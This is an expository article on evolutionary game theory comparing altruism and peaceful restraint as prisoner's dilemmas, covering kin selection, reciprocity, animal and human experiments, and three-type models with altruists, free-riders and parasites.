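The last newcomer takes more from each victim than the mild parasite did, but it wastes less effort. Since the amounts taken cancel out across the population, only the difference in wasted effort affects the average. The harm a parasite does to its victims is therefore a poor guide to how much its spread will harm the population.

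### Whether leaving others alone is cooperation

Many biologists would object to calling the free-rider a cooperator when it only eats its own fish. Definitions from 2007 by Ralph Bergmüller and colleagues and, separately, by Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner require a cooperative act to benefit its recipient, so a passive individual does not qualify.

West, Griffin and Gardner also require that the behaviour evolved at least partly because of that benefit. Requejo-Martínez objects that definitions based on how selection favours a behaviour fail when selection acts against it. In a well-mixed population, selection acts against cooperators in every prisoner's dilemma. An altruist that is dying out among free-riders still helps its partners, and it would be strange to call it cooperative only once something allowed it to spread.

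Requejo-Martínez's test counts peace as cooperation, which fits poorly with his own general definition of cooperation as unforced "working together for a common purpose or benefit". Two gulls that ignore each other are not working together in any ordinary sense. He even counts an act that always fails to help as cooperative if it can't do harm, so an individual that never affected anyone would count as cooperative.

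Philosophers and economists more readily count restraint as a contribution to a public good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people can contribute either by giving up resources or by constraining their own actions, as when they limit pollution. The entry treats Thomas Hobbes's account of civil peace as an example of restraint. In that account, everyone is better off if nobody attacks anyone, but this requires a ruler strong enough to give people a reason to hold back.

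However, someone who limits their pollution gives something up, while a gull too weak to steal does not. This difference matters if cooperation has to be an effort or a choice. It doesn't affect the replicator equation, because a gull that is too weak to steal and one that chooses not to have the same effects on themselves and their partners.

Whether doing nothing benefits anyone also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a passive partner, a free-rider provides nothing. Where everyone steals, an individual that stops stealing gives up the 2 it would have gained and leaves its partner 3 better off, so its restraint meets even the requirement of a positive benefit. The stricter definitions are closer to ordinary speech and distinguish helping from not harming. But they don't affect whether the game between free-riders and parasites is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends only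 on the order of the four payoffs. "Cooperator" in this game is best understood as the name of a role.

Toxin-producing bacteria show why one label for an organism is not enough. Rankin and colleagues point out that an immune bacterium may gain by leaving toxin production to its clonemates. It then cooperates with its susceptible neighbours by sparing them, but free-rides on the clonemates that die to clear the space.

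Writers use the words "free-rider" and "parasite" in different senses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases of restraint, the free rider keeps polluting while others hold back, which is the role Requejo-Martínez gives to the parasite. The philosopher David Gauthier defined both words differently again in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His free-rider obtains a benefit without paying its full cost, while his parasite gets one by shifting some of the cost on to someone else. A factory owner who saves money by letting smoke drift over the neighbours is a parasite in this sense, even though he takes nothing from them that he could use himself. A gull that catches its own fish and leaves the other birds alone is neither a free-rider nor a parasite by these definitions.

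## How the two dilemmas are alike and how they differ

Adding 1 to every payoff in the game between free-riders and parasites with b_p = 3 and c_p = 1 produces the game between free-riders and altruists that lose 2 to give 3. Because of this match, Requejo-Martínez asked whether the mechanisms that biologists have found for the evolution of altruism also explain why animals leave each other alone.

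### One game plus a constant

Adding the cost of stealing, c_p, to every payoff in the parasite game gives the middle column below.

| | Parasite game | Parasite game plus c_p | Altruist game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | b_p − c_p | b_p | b_a |
| **R** | 0 | c_p | b_a − c_a |
| **P** | −c_p | 0 | 0 |
| **S** | −b_p | −(b_p − c_p) | −c_a |

The last two columns are identical when *b_a = b_p* and *c_a = b_p − c_p*. For example, when *b_p* = 3 and *c_p* = 1, the parasite payoffs are 2, 0, −1 and −3. Adding 1 to each gives 3, 1, 0 and −2, which are the altruist payoffs when *b_a* = 3 and *c_a* = 2.

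The two match because a parasite that stops stealing gives up 2 and leaves its partner 3 better off, just as this altruist does by helping. This substitution turns the condition b_a > c_a > 0 into b_p > c_p > 0, so every prisoner's dilemma between free-riders and parasites corresponds to one between altruists and free-riders.

Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix doesn't affect the replicator equation, so cooperators decline equally fast in both twins. In the example, dx/dt = −2x(1 − x) for both altruists and peaceful free-riders. The same holds for any rule that depends only on payoff differences, such as one in which individuals copy a neighbour more readily the more its payoff exceeds their own. Someone who recorded only the shares of the two types therefore couldn't tell whether free-riders were replacing altruists or parasites were replacing free-riders.

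The two games differ in average fitness. If x is the share of cooperators, the average is x c_p in the altruist game and x c_p − c_p in the parasite game, so for the same x it is always c_p lower in the parasite game. In the example, the average falls from 1 to 0 as altruists disappear, and from 0 to −1 as parasites spread.

To use this difference, a biologist has to know which level of fitness counts as zero. One way would be to measure the fitness of passive individuals kept apart from the others. If they do as well as a population of cooperators, the defectors are parasites, and if they do only as well as a population of defectors, the cooperators are altruists. This is harder with animals that suffer from isolation itself. A gull kept away from its flock, for example, avoids thieves but also loses the benefits of living in a flock.

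### How much assortment each dilemma needs

Requejo-Martínez attributes every mechanism that rescues cooperators to assortment. To measure it, suppose that an individual meets its own type for certain with probability q and otherwise meets a random member of the population. An altruist's partner is then more likely to be an altruist than a free-rider's partner is, and the difference between the two probabilities is q. Altruists therefore receive q b_a more than free-riders on average, but they pay c_a. Selection favours altruism when

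q > c_a/b_a.

Replacing c_a with b_p − c_p and b_a with b_p gives the condition for restraint:

q > 1 − c_p/b_p.

The second condition also follows from the parasite game. A parasite's chance of meeting a parasite is again q higher than a free-rider's, so it loses q b_p more to theft. It gains b_p − c_p by stealing. Selection favors restraint when the extra loss exceeds this gain.

When assortment comes from kinship, the first condition is Hamilton's rule. William Hamilton proved in 1964 that costly help can evolve if r > c/b, where r is the genetic relatedness of helper and recipient. J. B. S. Haldane had expressed the idea earlier, remarking that he would risk his life for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother. (Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and cousins 1/8.) George Price's work in 1970 changed how biologists interpret the rule. Altruists' help must reach other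 altruists, but shared ancestry is only one way to bring this about.

Hamilton's rule also applies to harmful behavior. A thief gains b_p − c_p and its victim loses b_p. The victim's loss is weighted by r, the relatedness between thief and victim, so selection opposes stealing when r b_p > b_p − c_p, which is again r > 1 − c_p/b_p.

A higher cost therefore makes help harder to sustain in one game and theft easier to prevent in the other. The table shows both conditions for a benefit of 3.

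| Cost | Altruism needs q above | Restraint needs q above | Full siblings, q = 1/2 | Four neighbours, q = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Altruism spreads, but so does theft | Altruism fails and theft spreads |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Altruism fails, and so does theft | Altruism fails and theft spreads |

With a cost of 1, selection would favor helping a sibling over being passive, but it would also favor robbing a sibling over being passive. A thief gains 2 and its sibling loses 3, but because their relatedness is 1/2, the loss counts for only 1.5, which is less than the thief's gain.

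The last column uses a rule that Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues published in 2006 for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Altruism can spread if b/c exceeds that number, so q is 1/4 with four neighbours. Altruists who give 3 would succeed on such a network only if they lost less than 0.75 by giving it. Peaceful individuals would succeed only if thieves had to give up more than 2.25 to take 3. The rule assumes that when an individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the empty place.

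### When the mechanisms carry over

Requejo-Martínez divides the mechanisms into structural ones, which work however simple the organisms are, and behavioural ones, which may need memory or recognition. He writes that kin selection, group selection and networks work against parasites "without modification". Where selection depends only on payoff differences, this follows because the twins are equivalent. But reproduction often depends on total fitness, and the game's payoffs are only part of that.

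Suppose generations don't overlap, the population has a fixed size, and each type's share of the next generation is proportional to the offspring it produces. Suppose also that each individual has 4 offspring plus its payoff, and that half the population cooperates. In the altruist twin, altruists average 3.5 offspring and free-riders 5.5, so free-riders make up 61% of the next generation. In the parasite twin, free-riders average 2.5 and parasites 4.5, so parasites make up 64%. The parasites' share is larger because the same difference of 2 offspring is a larger proportional advantage when everyone has fewer.

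If each individual instead had 100 offspring before the game's effects, the defectors' share would be 50.5% in both twins. Theorists call this weak selection, meaning the game has little influence on reproduction, and the formula for four neighbours assumes it. In a very large population, strong selection would change only the speed of the takeover, since the type with more offspring still gains. In a small population, where a type can also die out by chance, the size of the proportional advantage affects which type is likely to take over.

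The equivalence also requires that population size be fixed, or at least that it not affect who meets whom or which groups survive. Suppose that members of a group need a payoff of at least 0 to replace themselves, and that the group dies out if they don't. A group with only free-riders survives because each earns 0, while a group with only parasites dies out because each earns −1. Peaceful groups could then move into the empty territory, so group selection would work better against theft than against free-riding, even though the payoff differences within each group are the same.

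Uneven networks are another exception. One individual might have ten neighbours that interact only with it. If all eleven are altruists who give up 2 to provide 3, the central individual earns 10 and each neighbour earns 1. If all eleven are peaceful free-riders in the parasite twin, everyone earns 0. Adding 1 to the payoff from each interaction adds 10 to the central individual's total but only 1 to each neighbour's, so the twins differ by more than a constant. Individuals that copy whoever has the highest total would have a reason to copy the central altruist but not the central peaceful free-rider. The equivalence would return if they compared average payoffs per interaction instead.

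An individual may also be able to avoid partners and earn 0. This would be worse than staying in a population of altruists, where everyone earns more than 0, but better than staying in a population of parasites, where everyone earns −c_p. Adding c_p to every payoff from the game would remove the incentive to leave, since parasites would then earn 0, the same as an individual alone.

### Stopping help and starting harm

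Reciprocity works differently in the two games because it requires individuals to change their behaviour in response to a partner. Its best-known form is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability q.

When two tit-for-tat altruists meet, each earns b_a − c_a in every round, for an average total of (b_a − c_a)/(1 − q). A free-rider that meets one of them receives b_a in the first round and nothing after that. Tit for tat resists free-riders when its average total exceeds b_a, which simplifies to q > c_a/b_a.

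In the parasite game, the corresponding strategy leaves its partner alone at first but steals from anyone that has just stolen from it. Two such players earn 0. A parasite that meets one gains b_p − c_p in the first round, and after that both steal and each loses c_p per round. The expected number of later rounds is q/(1 − q), so theft doesn't pay when

b_p − c_p < c_p q/(1 − q),

which reduces to q > 1 − c_p/b_p. With b_p = 3 and c_p = 1, the thief gains 2 at first and then loses 1 in every later round, so it must expect more than two later rounds before theft becomes a mistake. The threshold is the same for a thief that steals once and then behaves. It gains 2 and loses 3 if there is a second round, so it also needs q above 2/3 to be deterred.

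Reciprocity has the same algebra in both dilemmas but requires different behaviour. An altruist retaliates by withholding help, which any organism that can help can presumably do. A passive individual retaliates by starting to steal, which requires the strength to take something as well as the ability to recognise a thief. A gull too weak to rob its neighbours can't use this strategy. Requejo-Martínez therefore makes an exception for reciprocity in his claim that the mechanisms carry over unchanged.

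With the same payoffs, a victim that steals back at least gains 2 in that round compared with staying passive. The article *Punishment* treats both withholding help and exploiting cheats in return as fairly easy to explain by natural selection, and reserves the word "punishment" for a more puzzling behaviour. Under the definition it takes from Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker, a punisher temporarily lowers its own payoff to harm a cheat, and recovers the loss because the cheat later cooperates more with it.

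Altruists in pairs seldom need such punishment, because they can stop helping. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* points out that in larger groups, cooperators who withdraw avoid exploitation but also lose the benefits of cooperating with each other. Cooperators can instead punish only the free-riders, but then those who leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish.

Requejo-Martínez suggests that punishment of thieves evolved alongside peaceful animal groups, and cites a review by the psychologist Keith Jensen which observes that animals punish thieves much more often than they punish lazy but harmless individuals. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* fits this pattern. Females that shared the care of their young did not punish "lazy" partners, nor did they nurse longer to make up for a partner's absence, at least within 12 hours.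 The study also found few examples of punishment sustaining shared care of young in other species.

But animals can also use harm to enforce exploitation. *Human and nonhuman norms* lists client fish, which defend themselves by punishing cleaner fish that eat their mucus instead of their parasites. It also lists brown-headed cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and destroy the entire nest if the host rejects an egg. This retaliation punishes the host for resisting, so it makes restraint less likely to spread.

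### Chimpanzees and stolen food

Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, tested whether captive chimpanzees would retaliate against theft. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* describes the set-up. A chimpanzee sat in a cage with food within reach on a sliding table outside. It could pull a rope to collapse the table and drop the food to the floor, where no one could get it.

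Chimpanzees almost never collapsed the table while eating from it. When a chimpanzee in another cage stole the food by sliding the table out of reach, the victim collapsed the table 50 percent of the time. But chimpanzees that could see the food and had no access to it did not collapse the table merely because another was eating. Jensen told Live Science that the victims of theft became "exploding black balls of rage".

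The victims did not get their food back, so this was closer to punishment than to stealing in return, although it meets Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition of punishment only if thieves steal less afterwards. The victim also lost little by retaliating, since the food was already gone. *When it comes to food, chimps only think of themselves* (2012) describes an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. The apes in that experiment did not seem to care whether food was stolen, as long as they got something. Chimpanzees may therefore retaliate against theft only when they lose little by doing so.

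Chimpanzees also seem to retaliate only on their own behalf. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, researchers could not get laboratory chimpanzees to collapse a thief's food tray when the thief had robbed someone else. If so, chimpanzees are unlikely to punish a thief that never meets the same victim twice.

Other monkeys and apes may differ in what provokes them. Hathaway (2016), in *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*, reports that capuchin monkeys collapsed a partner's table even when the partner merely had more food. None of these experiments directly compares the two dilemmas. The chimpanzees faced either theft or a harmless difference in who had food, but comparing theft with free-riding would require a partner that accepted help and then refused to return it.

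### People who provide and people who maintain

Researchers can make this comparison more directly with people. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, put participants into groups of four with a shared pool. In the Provision game, each member had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a pool that started empty. In the Maintenance game, the pool started with 80 tokens and each member could withdraw up to 20.

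A token was worth 1 money unit to the member who held it, while a token in the pool was worth 0.4 to each of the four members. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 and gave the others 1.2 in total, while withdrawing one earned the taker 0.6 and cost the others 1.2 in total. In both games, each member earned 32 under full cooperation and 20 under full defection.

These games are even more alike than the twin matrices, because their payoffs are equal, not just the differences between payoffs. The experimenters achieved this by giving groups a better starting position in Maintenance, where each member earns 32 if nobody does anything, compared with 20 in Provision. Players who cared only about money would treat the games identically.

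Among 288 people who played once, the pool ended up smaller in Maintenance than in Provision, with an average of 23.8 tokens compared with 32.6. For another 160 people who played 27 rounds in fixed groups, the averages were 10.6 and 16.9. When another 256 people changed groups every round, the pool started out 23% smaller in Maintenance, but cooperation then collapsed in both games to about 5% of the best possible level.

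Before these games, participants stated what they would do for each possible average contribution or withdrawal by the others. In Provision, 64% were conditional cooperators, who would contribute more if the others did, and 17% were free-riders, who would never contribute. In Maintenance, only 42% were conditional cooperators, and 28% would always withdraw the maximum. So people responded less to others' restraint than to their generosity. Gächter and colleagues suggest that contributing looks more generous than leaving the pool alone because it is an act rather than an omission.

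In a fourth experiment with 172 people, members could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone in their group. They punished more heavily in Maintenance than in Provision when someone cooperated less than they did, and the people they punished also responded more strongly. The average pool rose to 43.1 tokens in Maintenance and 44.1 in Provision, which removed the gap between the two. The difference in punishment resembles Requejo-Martínez's contrast between thieves and lazy individuals. However, Gächter and colleagues cite evidence that people consider failing to contribute more blameworthy than exploiting an existing good, so moral disapproval alone probably doesn't explain the harsher punishment. They think it more likely that Maintenance needs stronger punishment because people cooperate less there voluntarily.

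Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which game produces more cooperation, and some found no difference. To see why, Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments with random groups of their participants, using the attitudes and beliefs the participants had stated. Cooperation was lower in Maintenance in 70% of the simulations, so a single experiment could easily miss the difference or find the opposite.

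The result did hold up in a larger and more varied sample. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, repeated the one-round games online with 704 people in the United States. Participants contributed 52% of their tokens in Provision and left 39% in the pool in Maintenance. Maintenance again had fewer conditional cooperators and more free-riders. In another experiment, 696 students answered eight paid questions about the games' incentives before playing. Some misunderstood the incentives, in different ways in the two games, but the difference in conditional cooperation remained after allowing for this.

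*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* also found large differences between the games in two experiments with time limits, and warns against assuming that people treat formally equivalent dilemmas alike. The comparison with parasites is still imperfect, because someone who withdraws tokens takes from a common pool that includes their own share, and the loss is spread over three people. A gull that snatches a fish has one victim, which may react quite differently.

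### Rivalry over what is shared

These experiments deliberately leave out another difference between real commons and public goods. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be kept from using it. Fish in the sea and national defence are both hard to exclude people from, but only the fish are rival. Dionisio and Gordo (2006) argue in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma* that the prisoner's dilemma obscures this difference. It represents overfishing and refusing to pay for defence as the same choice to defect, which gives what they call the "false idea" that the two conflicts are symmetric.

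They compare two models of fitness. The first, by the biologist Steven Frank, could describe viruses that compete inside a bacterial cell. If z is a virus's competitiveness and Z is the average in its cell, its fitness is

(z/Z)(1 − Z).

The first factor is the virus's share of the cell's resources, which shrinks when its rivals become more competitive. The second factor is the damage that competition does to all the viruses in the cell.

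The other model, by Sam Brown, describes parasites that cooperate to manipulate their host. If s is a parasite's contribution, S is the average contribution and n is the number of parasites, its fitness is

(1 − ks)(1 + βnS),

where k sets the cost of contributing and β sets the benefit that each parasite receives. A parasite that contributes nothing saves its own cost but does not reduce what the others receive from a given total effort. No factor here compares an individual with its group's average, as z/Z does in the first model.

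Relatedness r within the group affects the two models differently. In the first, competitiveness settles at 1 − r, so any increase in relatedness reduces it. In the second, nobody contributes until r exceeds k/(βn), after which contributions increase with r. This explains why two models of how parasites harm their hosts had reached opposite conclusions. Closely related parasites do less harm if the harm comes from competing over the host, but they may do more if it comes from working together to exploit it.

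This argument does not contradict the equivalence between the twin games, because the factor z/Z violates the assumption of additive payoffs. A virus's gain from competing harder depends on how hard the others compete, whereas Requejo-Martínez's parasite always takes b_p. But many real resources are rival in this way, which limits where the equivalence applies.

Dionisio and Gordo also vary two features at once. Their commons is rival and needs restraint, while their public good is non-rival and needs contributions. But a non-rival good can also need restraint. Clean air needs restraint from polluters, yet one person's breathing leaves no less for anyone else. The asymmetry they find comes from rivalry, so it would not appear in every conflict between peaceful individuals and harmful ones.

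Both dilemmas can occur in one organism. Many bacteria release siderophores, molecules that bind iron so that cells can absorb it. Any nearby cell can use them, even one that makes none, so Dionisio and Gordo class siderophore production as a public goods dilemma. Once a siderophore has bound iron, a cell that takes it up leaves less for its neighbours, and the same bacteria then compete over a commons.

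## Altruists, free-riders and parasites in one population

Suppose a flock contains some gulls that warn the others of predators, some that only catch their own fish and some that steal. Requejo-Martínez combined his two dilemmas into a single game to see what happens when altruists, free-riders and parasites all meet. His payoff matrix is:

| | meets an altruist | meets a free-rider | meets a parasite |
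|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist earns** | b_a − c_a | −c_a | −b_p − c_a |
| **Free-rider earns** | b_a | 0 | −b_p |
| **Parasite earns** | b_a + b_p − c_p | b_p − c_p | −c_p |

Seven of the nine cells come from the two earlier games. The other two describe an altruist and a parasite that meet each other. The altruist pays for its help and is also robbed, so it loses c_a + b_p. The parasite receives the help, takes b_p on top of it and pays only for the theft. With both benefits at 3 and both costs at 1, the payoffs are:

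| | meets an altruist | meets a free-rider | meets a parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist earns** | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| **Free-rider earns** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Parasite earns** | 5 | 2 | −1 |

### Altruists against parasites

In this example the altruist and the parasite are in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 2, P = −1 and S = −4. By the rule for additive payoffs, the parasite must do more for itself than the altruist does, and the altruist must do more for the pair. These conditions simplify to

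c_p < b_p + c_a and c_a < b_a + c_p.

Each type's cost must be less than its own benefit plus the other type's cost. If b_a > c_a > 0 and b_p > c_p > 0, both conditions hold, and all three pairs of types are in a prisoner's dilemma. But an altruist and a parasite can be in a prisoner's dilemma even if a parasite and a free-rider are not.

Suppose that an altruist gives up 1 to provide 3, while a parasite gives up 2.5 to take 2. Stealing leaves the parasite 0.5 worse off than a free-rider, so it is actually spiteful, but it still loses less than the altruist does by helping. Their payoffs are T = 2.5, R = 2, P = −2.5 and S = −3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If these were the only two types, the spiteful one would take over and the average payoff would fall from 2 to −2.5. A free-rider that then arose by mutation would take over and raise the average to 0.

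### Which type takes over

As in the two earlier games, free-riders earn c_a more than altruists, and parasites earn b_p − c_p more than free-riders, whatever the mixture of types. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of free-riders to altruists therefore grows exponentially at rate c_a, and the ratio of parasites to free-riders grows at rate b_p − c_p. If b_p > c_p, parasites take over from any starting population that includes them.

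Free-riders can increase for a while first. They spread as long as their payoff is above the population average, which happens when

c_a x_a > (b_p − c_p) x_p,

where x_a and x_p are the shares of altruists and parasites. If 98% of the population are altruists and 1% belong to each of the other types, free-riders rise only to about 2.4% before they start to decline. By then, parasites already make up about a third of the population.

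The average payoff is x_a(b_a − c_a) − x_p c_p. It falls throughout the takeover because the types that earn more for themselves add less to the total payoff. In the example it starts at 1.95 and ends at −c_p, or −1. Requejo-Martínez finds the same outcome, although his printed replicator equations contain a term, b_a x_a x_p, that should cancel given his own payoffs.

Assortment can change which type wins, but it can't make the three coexist if its strength is the same for everyone. Let q again measure assortment. Random partners give every type the same on average, so the types differ only in what they do to themselves and in what they receive, with probability q, from their own type:

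- An altruist scores q b_a − c_a.
- A free-rider scores 0.
- A parasite scores b_p − c_p − q b_p.

The type with the highest score takes over. Altruists beat parasites when

q > (c_a + b_p − c_p)/(b_a + b_p).

With benefits of 3 and costs of 1, parasites win if q is below 1/2 and altruists win if it is above. Free-riders never win. Selection favoured both helping and robbing a full sibling over doing nothing, and because q = 1/2 for full siblings, helping and robbing are tied.

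If both costs are 2 instead, parasites win when q is below 1/3, free-riders win between 1/3 and 2/3, and altruists win above 2/3. Free-riders can win in the middle range because they neither steal nor help, and so avoid the high costs of both.

### Coexistence through mutation

Requejo-Martínez then let some offspring differ from their parents. His replicator-mutator equation treats fitness as the number of offspring, which can't be negative, so he set it to

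1 − s + s × payoff,

where s is the strength of selection. He gave both benefits the value 2 and both costs the value 1, and chose s = 1/4. This is the strongest selection that keeps every fitness from falling below zero, and an altruist surrounded by parasites has a fitness of exactly 0.

He tried mutation rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45. All three types persisted, and as the rate rose, altruists and free-riders became more common, each approaching a third of the population. Reducing the payoff lost by helping or increasing the payoff lost by stealing also raised their shares.

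Some coexistence is inevitable because parasites keep producing offspring of the other types through mutation. Requejo-Martínez argues that mutation alone would keep each losing type at a share of μ/n, where μ is the mutation rate and n the number of types. Altruists and free-riders exceeded this share. He concludes that each can survive parasites only when the other is present, and that together they provide "an escape from the worst of the tragedies of the commons".

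His review does not compare these results with populations of only two types, but his equation makes the comparison possible. Let m be the probability that an offspring belongs to one particular other type. If mutation is rare, almost everyone is a parasite, with fitness f_p. New free-riders appear at rate m f_p, and selection removes each one at rate f_p − f_n, where f_n is a free-rider's fitness. The two processes balance when the share of free-riders is

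x_n ≈ m f_p/(f_p − f_n).

With Requejo-Martínez's numbers, a parasite among parasites has a fitness of 1/2 and a free-rider has 1/4, so free-riders settle at about 2m. Altruists have a fitness of 0 and settle at about m. Removing the altruists while keeping s and m the same doesn't change the formula, so free-riders still settle at about 2m. Altruists likewise stay at about m if the free-riders are removed instead.

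The baseline of μ/n is too low because it counts only new mutants. It would be right if mutants left no offspring, as is nearly true of altruists here. But a free-rider leaves half as many offspring as a parasite, so each new free-rider has an average of half a descendant in the next generation, a quarter in the one after, and so on. Including the original mutant, this adds up to two free-riders for every new one that arises by mutation.

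At higher mutation rates the full equation has to be solved numerically. The table uses m = μ/3, on the assumption that a mutant is equally likely to become any of the three types, including its parent's. This assumption fits the baseline of μ/n. The same m applies to the two-type populations.

| Mutation rate μ | Baseline μ/3 | Altruists, all three types | Altruists with parasites only | Free-riders, all three types | Free-riders with parasites only |
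|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.15 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.45 | 15.0% | 21.2% | 19.4% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

Altruists add at most about one percentage point to the share of free-riders, and free-riders add less than two to the share of altruists. Either type would exceed the baseline in a population where the only other type was parasites. Requejo-Martínez is right that the three types coexist, but free-riders do not need altruists to survive. Parasites are rarer in the three-type population mainly because their offspring can turn into two other types.

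Requejo-Martínez mentions a version of the equation in which individuals switch types at a fixed rate, independent of births, and says that it gives similar results. In that version b_a cancels out, so the altruists' help can't affect anyone's share. Costs affect the shares in both versions. When theft gains little and help has a low cost, the payoff gaps are small, so selection removes the losing types slowly and mutation spreads the population almost evenly across the types.

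The result also depends on which mutations are possible. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, re-examined two standard models, one of reciprocity and one of altruistic punishment. In both, every type was equally likely to mutate into any other. Other plausible assumptions about mutation led to less cooperation.

Here too, it may be easier for a parasite's offspring to lose the ability to steal than to acquire a way of helping. If parasites could produce only free-riders, and altruists could arise only from free-riders, the altruists' share would be about m² when mutation is rare. At a mutation rate of 0.05, that is roughly 0.03% instead of 1.8%.

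### Competition among defectors

Parasites make each other worse off, but this doesn't help altruists in the three-type game, because parasites rob altruists too. In *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, Doncaster, Jackson and Watson argue that competition can favour altruism when it lowers the payoff from defecting. Two defectors each earn 0 in the usual game, but in theirs they compete and each loses d. An altruist still gives b at a cost of c.

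How much this helps depends on how the loss arises. If each defector displaces the other, as when plants grow into each other's canopies, altruism requires a relatedness of

r > c/(b + d).

If each loses by withdrawing from the conflict, the condition is

r > (c − d)/b.

Suppose that b and c are both 0.4. Without competition, even helping an identical twin would bring no net gain. If competition lowers each defector's payoff by 0.3, altruism needs a relatedness above 0.57 under displacement, but only above 0.25, the relatedness of half-siblings, under withdrawal.

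The condition for displacement is a special case of the one for altruists against parasites, in which the parasite inflicts a loss of d and gains nothing for itself, so b_p and c_p both equal d. The more harm such defectors do to partners of their own type, the less assortment altruists need. Withdrawal helps altruists more because the defector bears the whole loss itself, even if its partner is unrelated.

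If d exceeds c, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a snowdrift game, because an altruist that meets a defector loses only c, while a second defector would lose d. For example, with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 2, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, S = −1 and P = −2, and half the population helps even if partners meet at random.

In such cases, Doncaster and colleagues call the helpers hosts rather than altruists, and the defectors parasites, because the beneficiary rather than the helper now drives the relationship. More competition among defectors is enough to cause this shift, even if the help and its cost stay the same.

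This is a snowdrift game only because altruists escape the loss that defectors impose on each other. If defectors also imposed a loss of 2 on altruists, S would be −3 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Doncaster and colleagues define b and c as net effects after accounting for competition, so c already includes an altruist's share of the damage. Whether competition favours altruism in a real population therefore depends on how much of it altruists avoid. Doncaster and colleagues note that African wild dogs gain more from living in large groups where the density of competitors is high, which fits the theory, but they knew of no direct test.

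### Jokers

A purely destructive type can also bring cooperators back. *The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011) adds "jokers" to a public goods game played in random groups of n. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce a good worth r, and cooperators and defectors share all the goods equally. Jokers get no share and always earn 0, but each does damage d, which the cooperators and defectors also split.

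The model works even in pairs, where it is easiest to see why. With r = 1.5 and d = 0.4, the payoffs are:

| | meets a cooperator | meets a defector | meets a joker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator earns** | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Defector earns** | 0.75 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Joker earns** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Defectors invade a population of cooperators because they earn 0.75 while the cooperators earn 0.5. Jokers then invade the defectors, who suffer the damage jokers cause and have no benefits left to share. But a cooperator among jokers earns 0.1, more than the jokers' 0, so cooperators return and the cycle starts again.

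Cooperators cannot replace jokers in Requejo-Martínez's game, because an altruist among parasites does worse than anyone else. A cooperator paired with a joker, however, keeps the whole good it makes, whereas it would keep only half if paired with a defector. The whole good is worth 1.5, which covers the cooperator's cost of 1 and the damage of 0.4. If jokers also took an equal share of the good, the cooperator would earn −0.65 and could not invade.

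Cooperating therefore has no fixed effect on the cooperator, and the payoffs don't add. In pairs, if z is the share of jokers, defectors earn

1 − r(1 + z)/2

more than cooperators. With r = 1.5, this is 0.25 when there are no jokers, falls to zero when jokers make up a third of the population, and approaches −0.5 as they take over. The matching gap between free-riders and altruists is always c_a.

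In larger groups, the cycle requires r > 1 + d(n − 1), so that a lone cooperator can survive the damage from n − 1 jokers. It also requires r < n, or defectors would not invade cooperators. Arenas and colleagues use groups of five with r = 3 and d = 0.4, so a lone cooperator earns 3 − 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. If d were above 0.5, the cooperator would earn less than 0 and jokers would take over permanently. If d were zero, jokers would simply abstain from the game. They would not harm defectors or replace them, and cooperators would die out.

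Mutation has a different effect here than in Requejo-Martínez's game. Without it, the population repeatedly comes close to consisting of a single type, getting closer and staying longer each time. Rare mutations turn this into a regular cycle of fixed size. When the mutation rate exceeds about 0.01, the population settles into a stable mixture instead. Similar cycles occur in an older model with "loners", who leave the game for a small fixed income, but mutation destroys those cycles.

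These results assume an infinite population. In *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012) simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 under three rules for how successful types spread. Cycles appeared in every case when mutation was rare. Under the simplest rule, individuals copied anyone they compared themselves with who earned more. With very rare mutations, the population then spent about a third of its time in each of three states: nearly all cooperators, nearly all defectors or nearly all jokers. At high mutation rates, defectors usually dominated.

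### Fighters on a lattice

Another model replaces parasites with individuals that gamble their wealth in fights. In *Contest dynamics between cooperation and exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 10,000 players sit on a square grid and interact with their four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b, which is between 1 and 2, and the cooperator earns nothing.

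Fighters force a contest on every neighbour. Each player stakes a fraction ρ of its wealth, divided among all the contests it faces in that round, and the winner takes the loser's stake. If the two stakes are r_i and r_j, the first player wins with probability

r_i^γ/(r_i^γ + r_j^γ).

This formula also comes from Gordon Tullock, but these fights waste nothing, unlike the thefts in his earlier work. Players keep 90% of their wealth from one round to the next and tend to copy wealthier neighbours.

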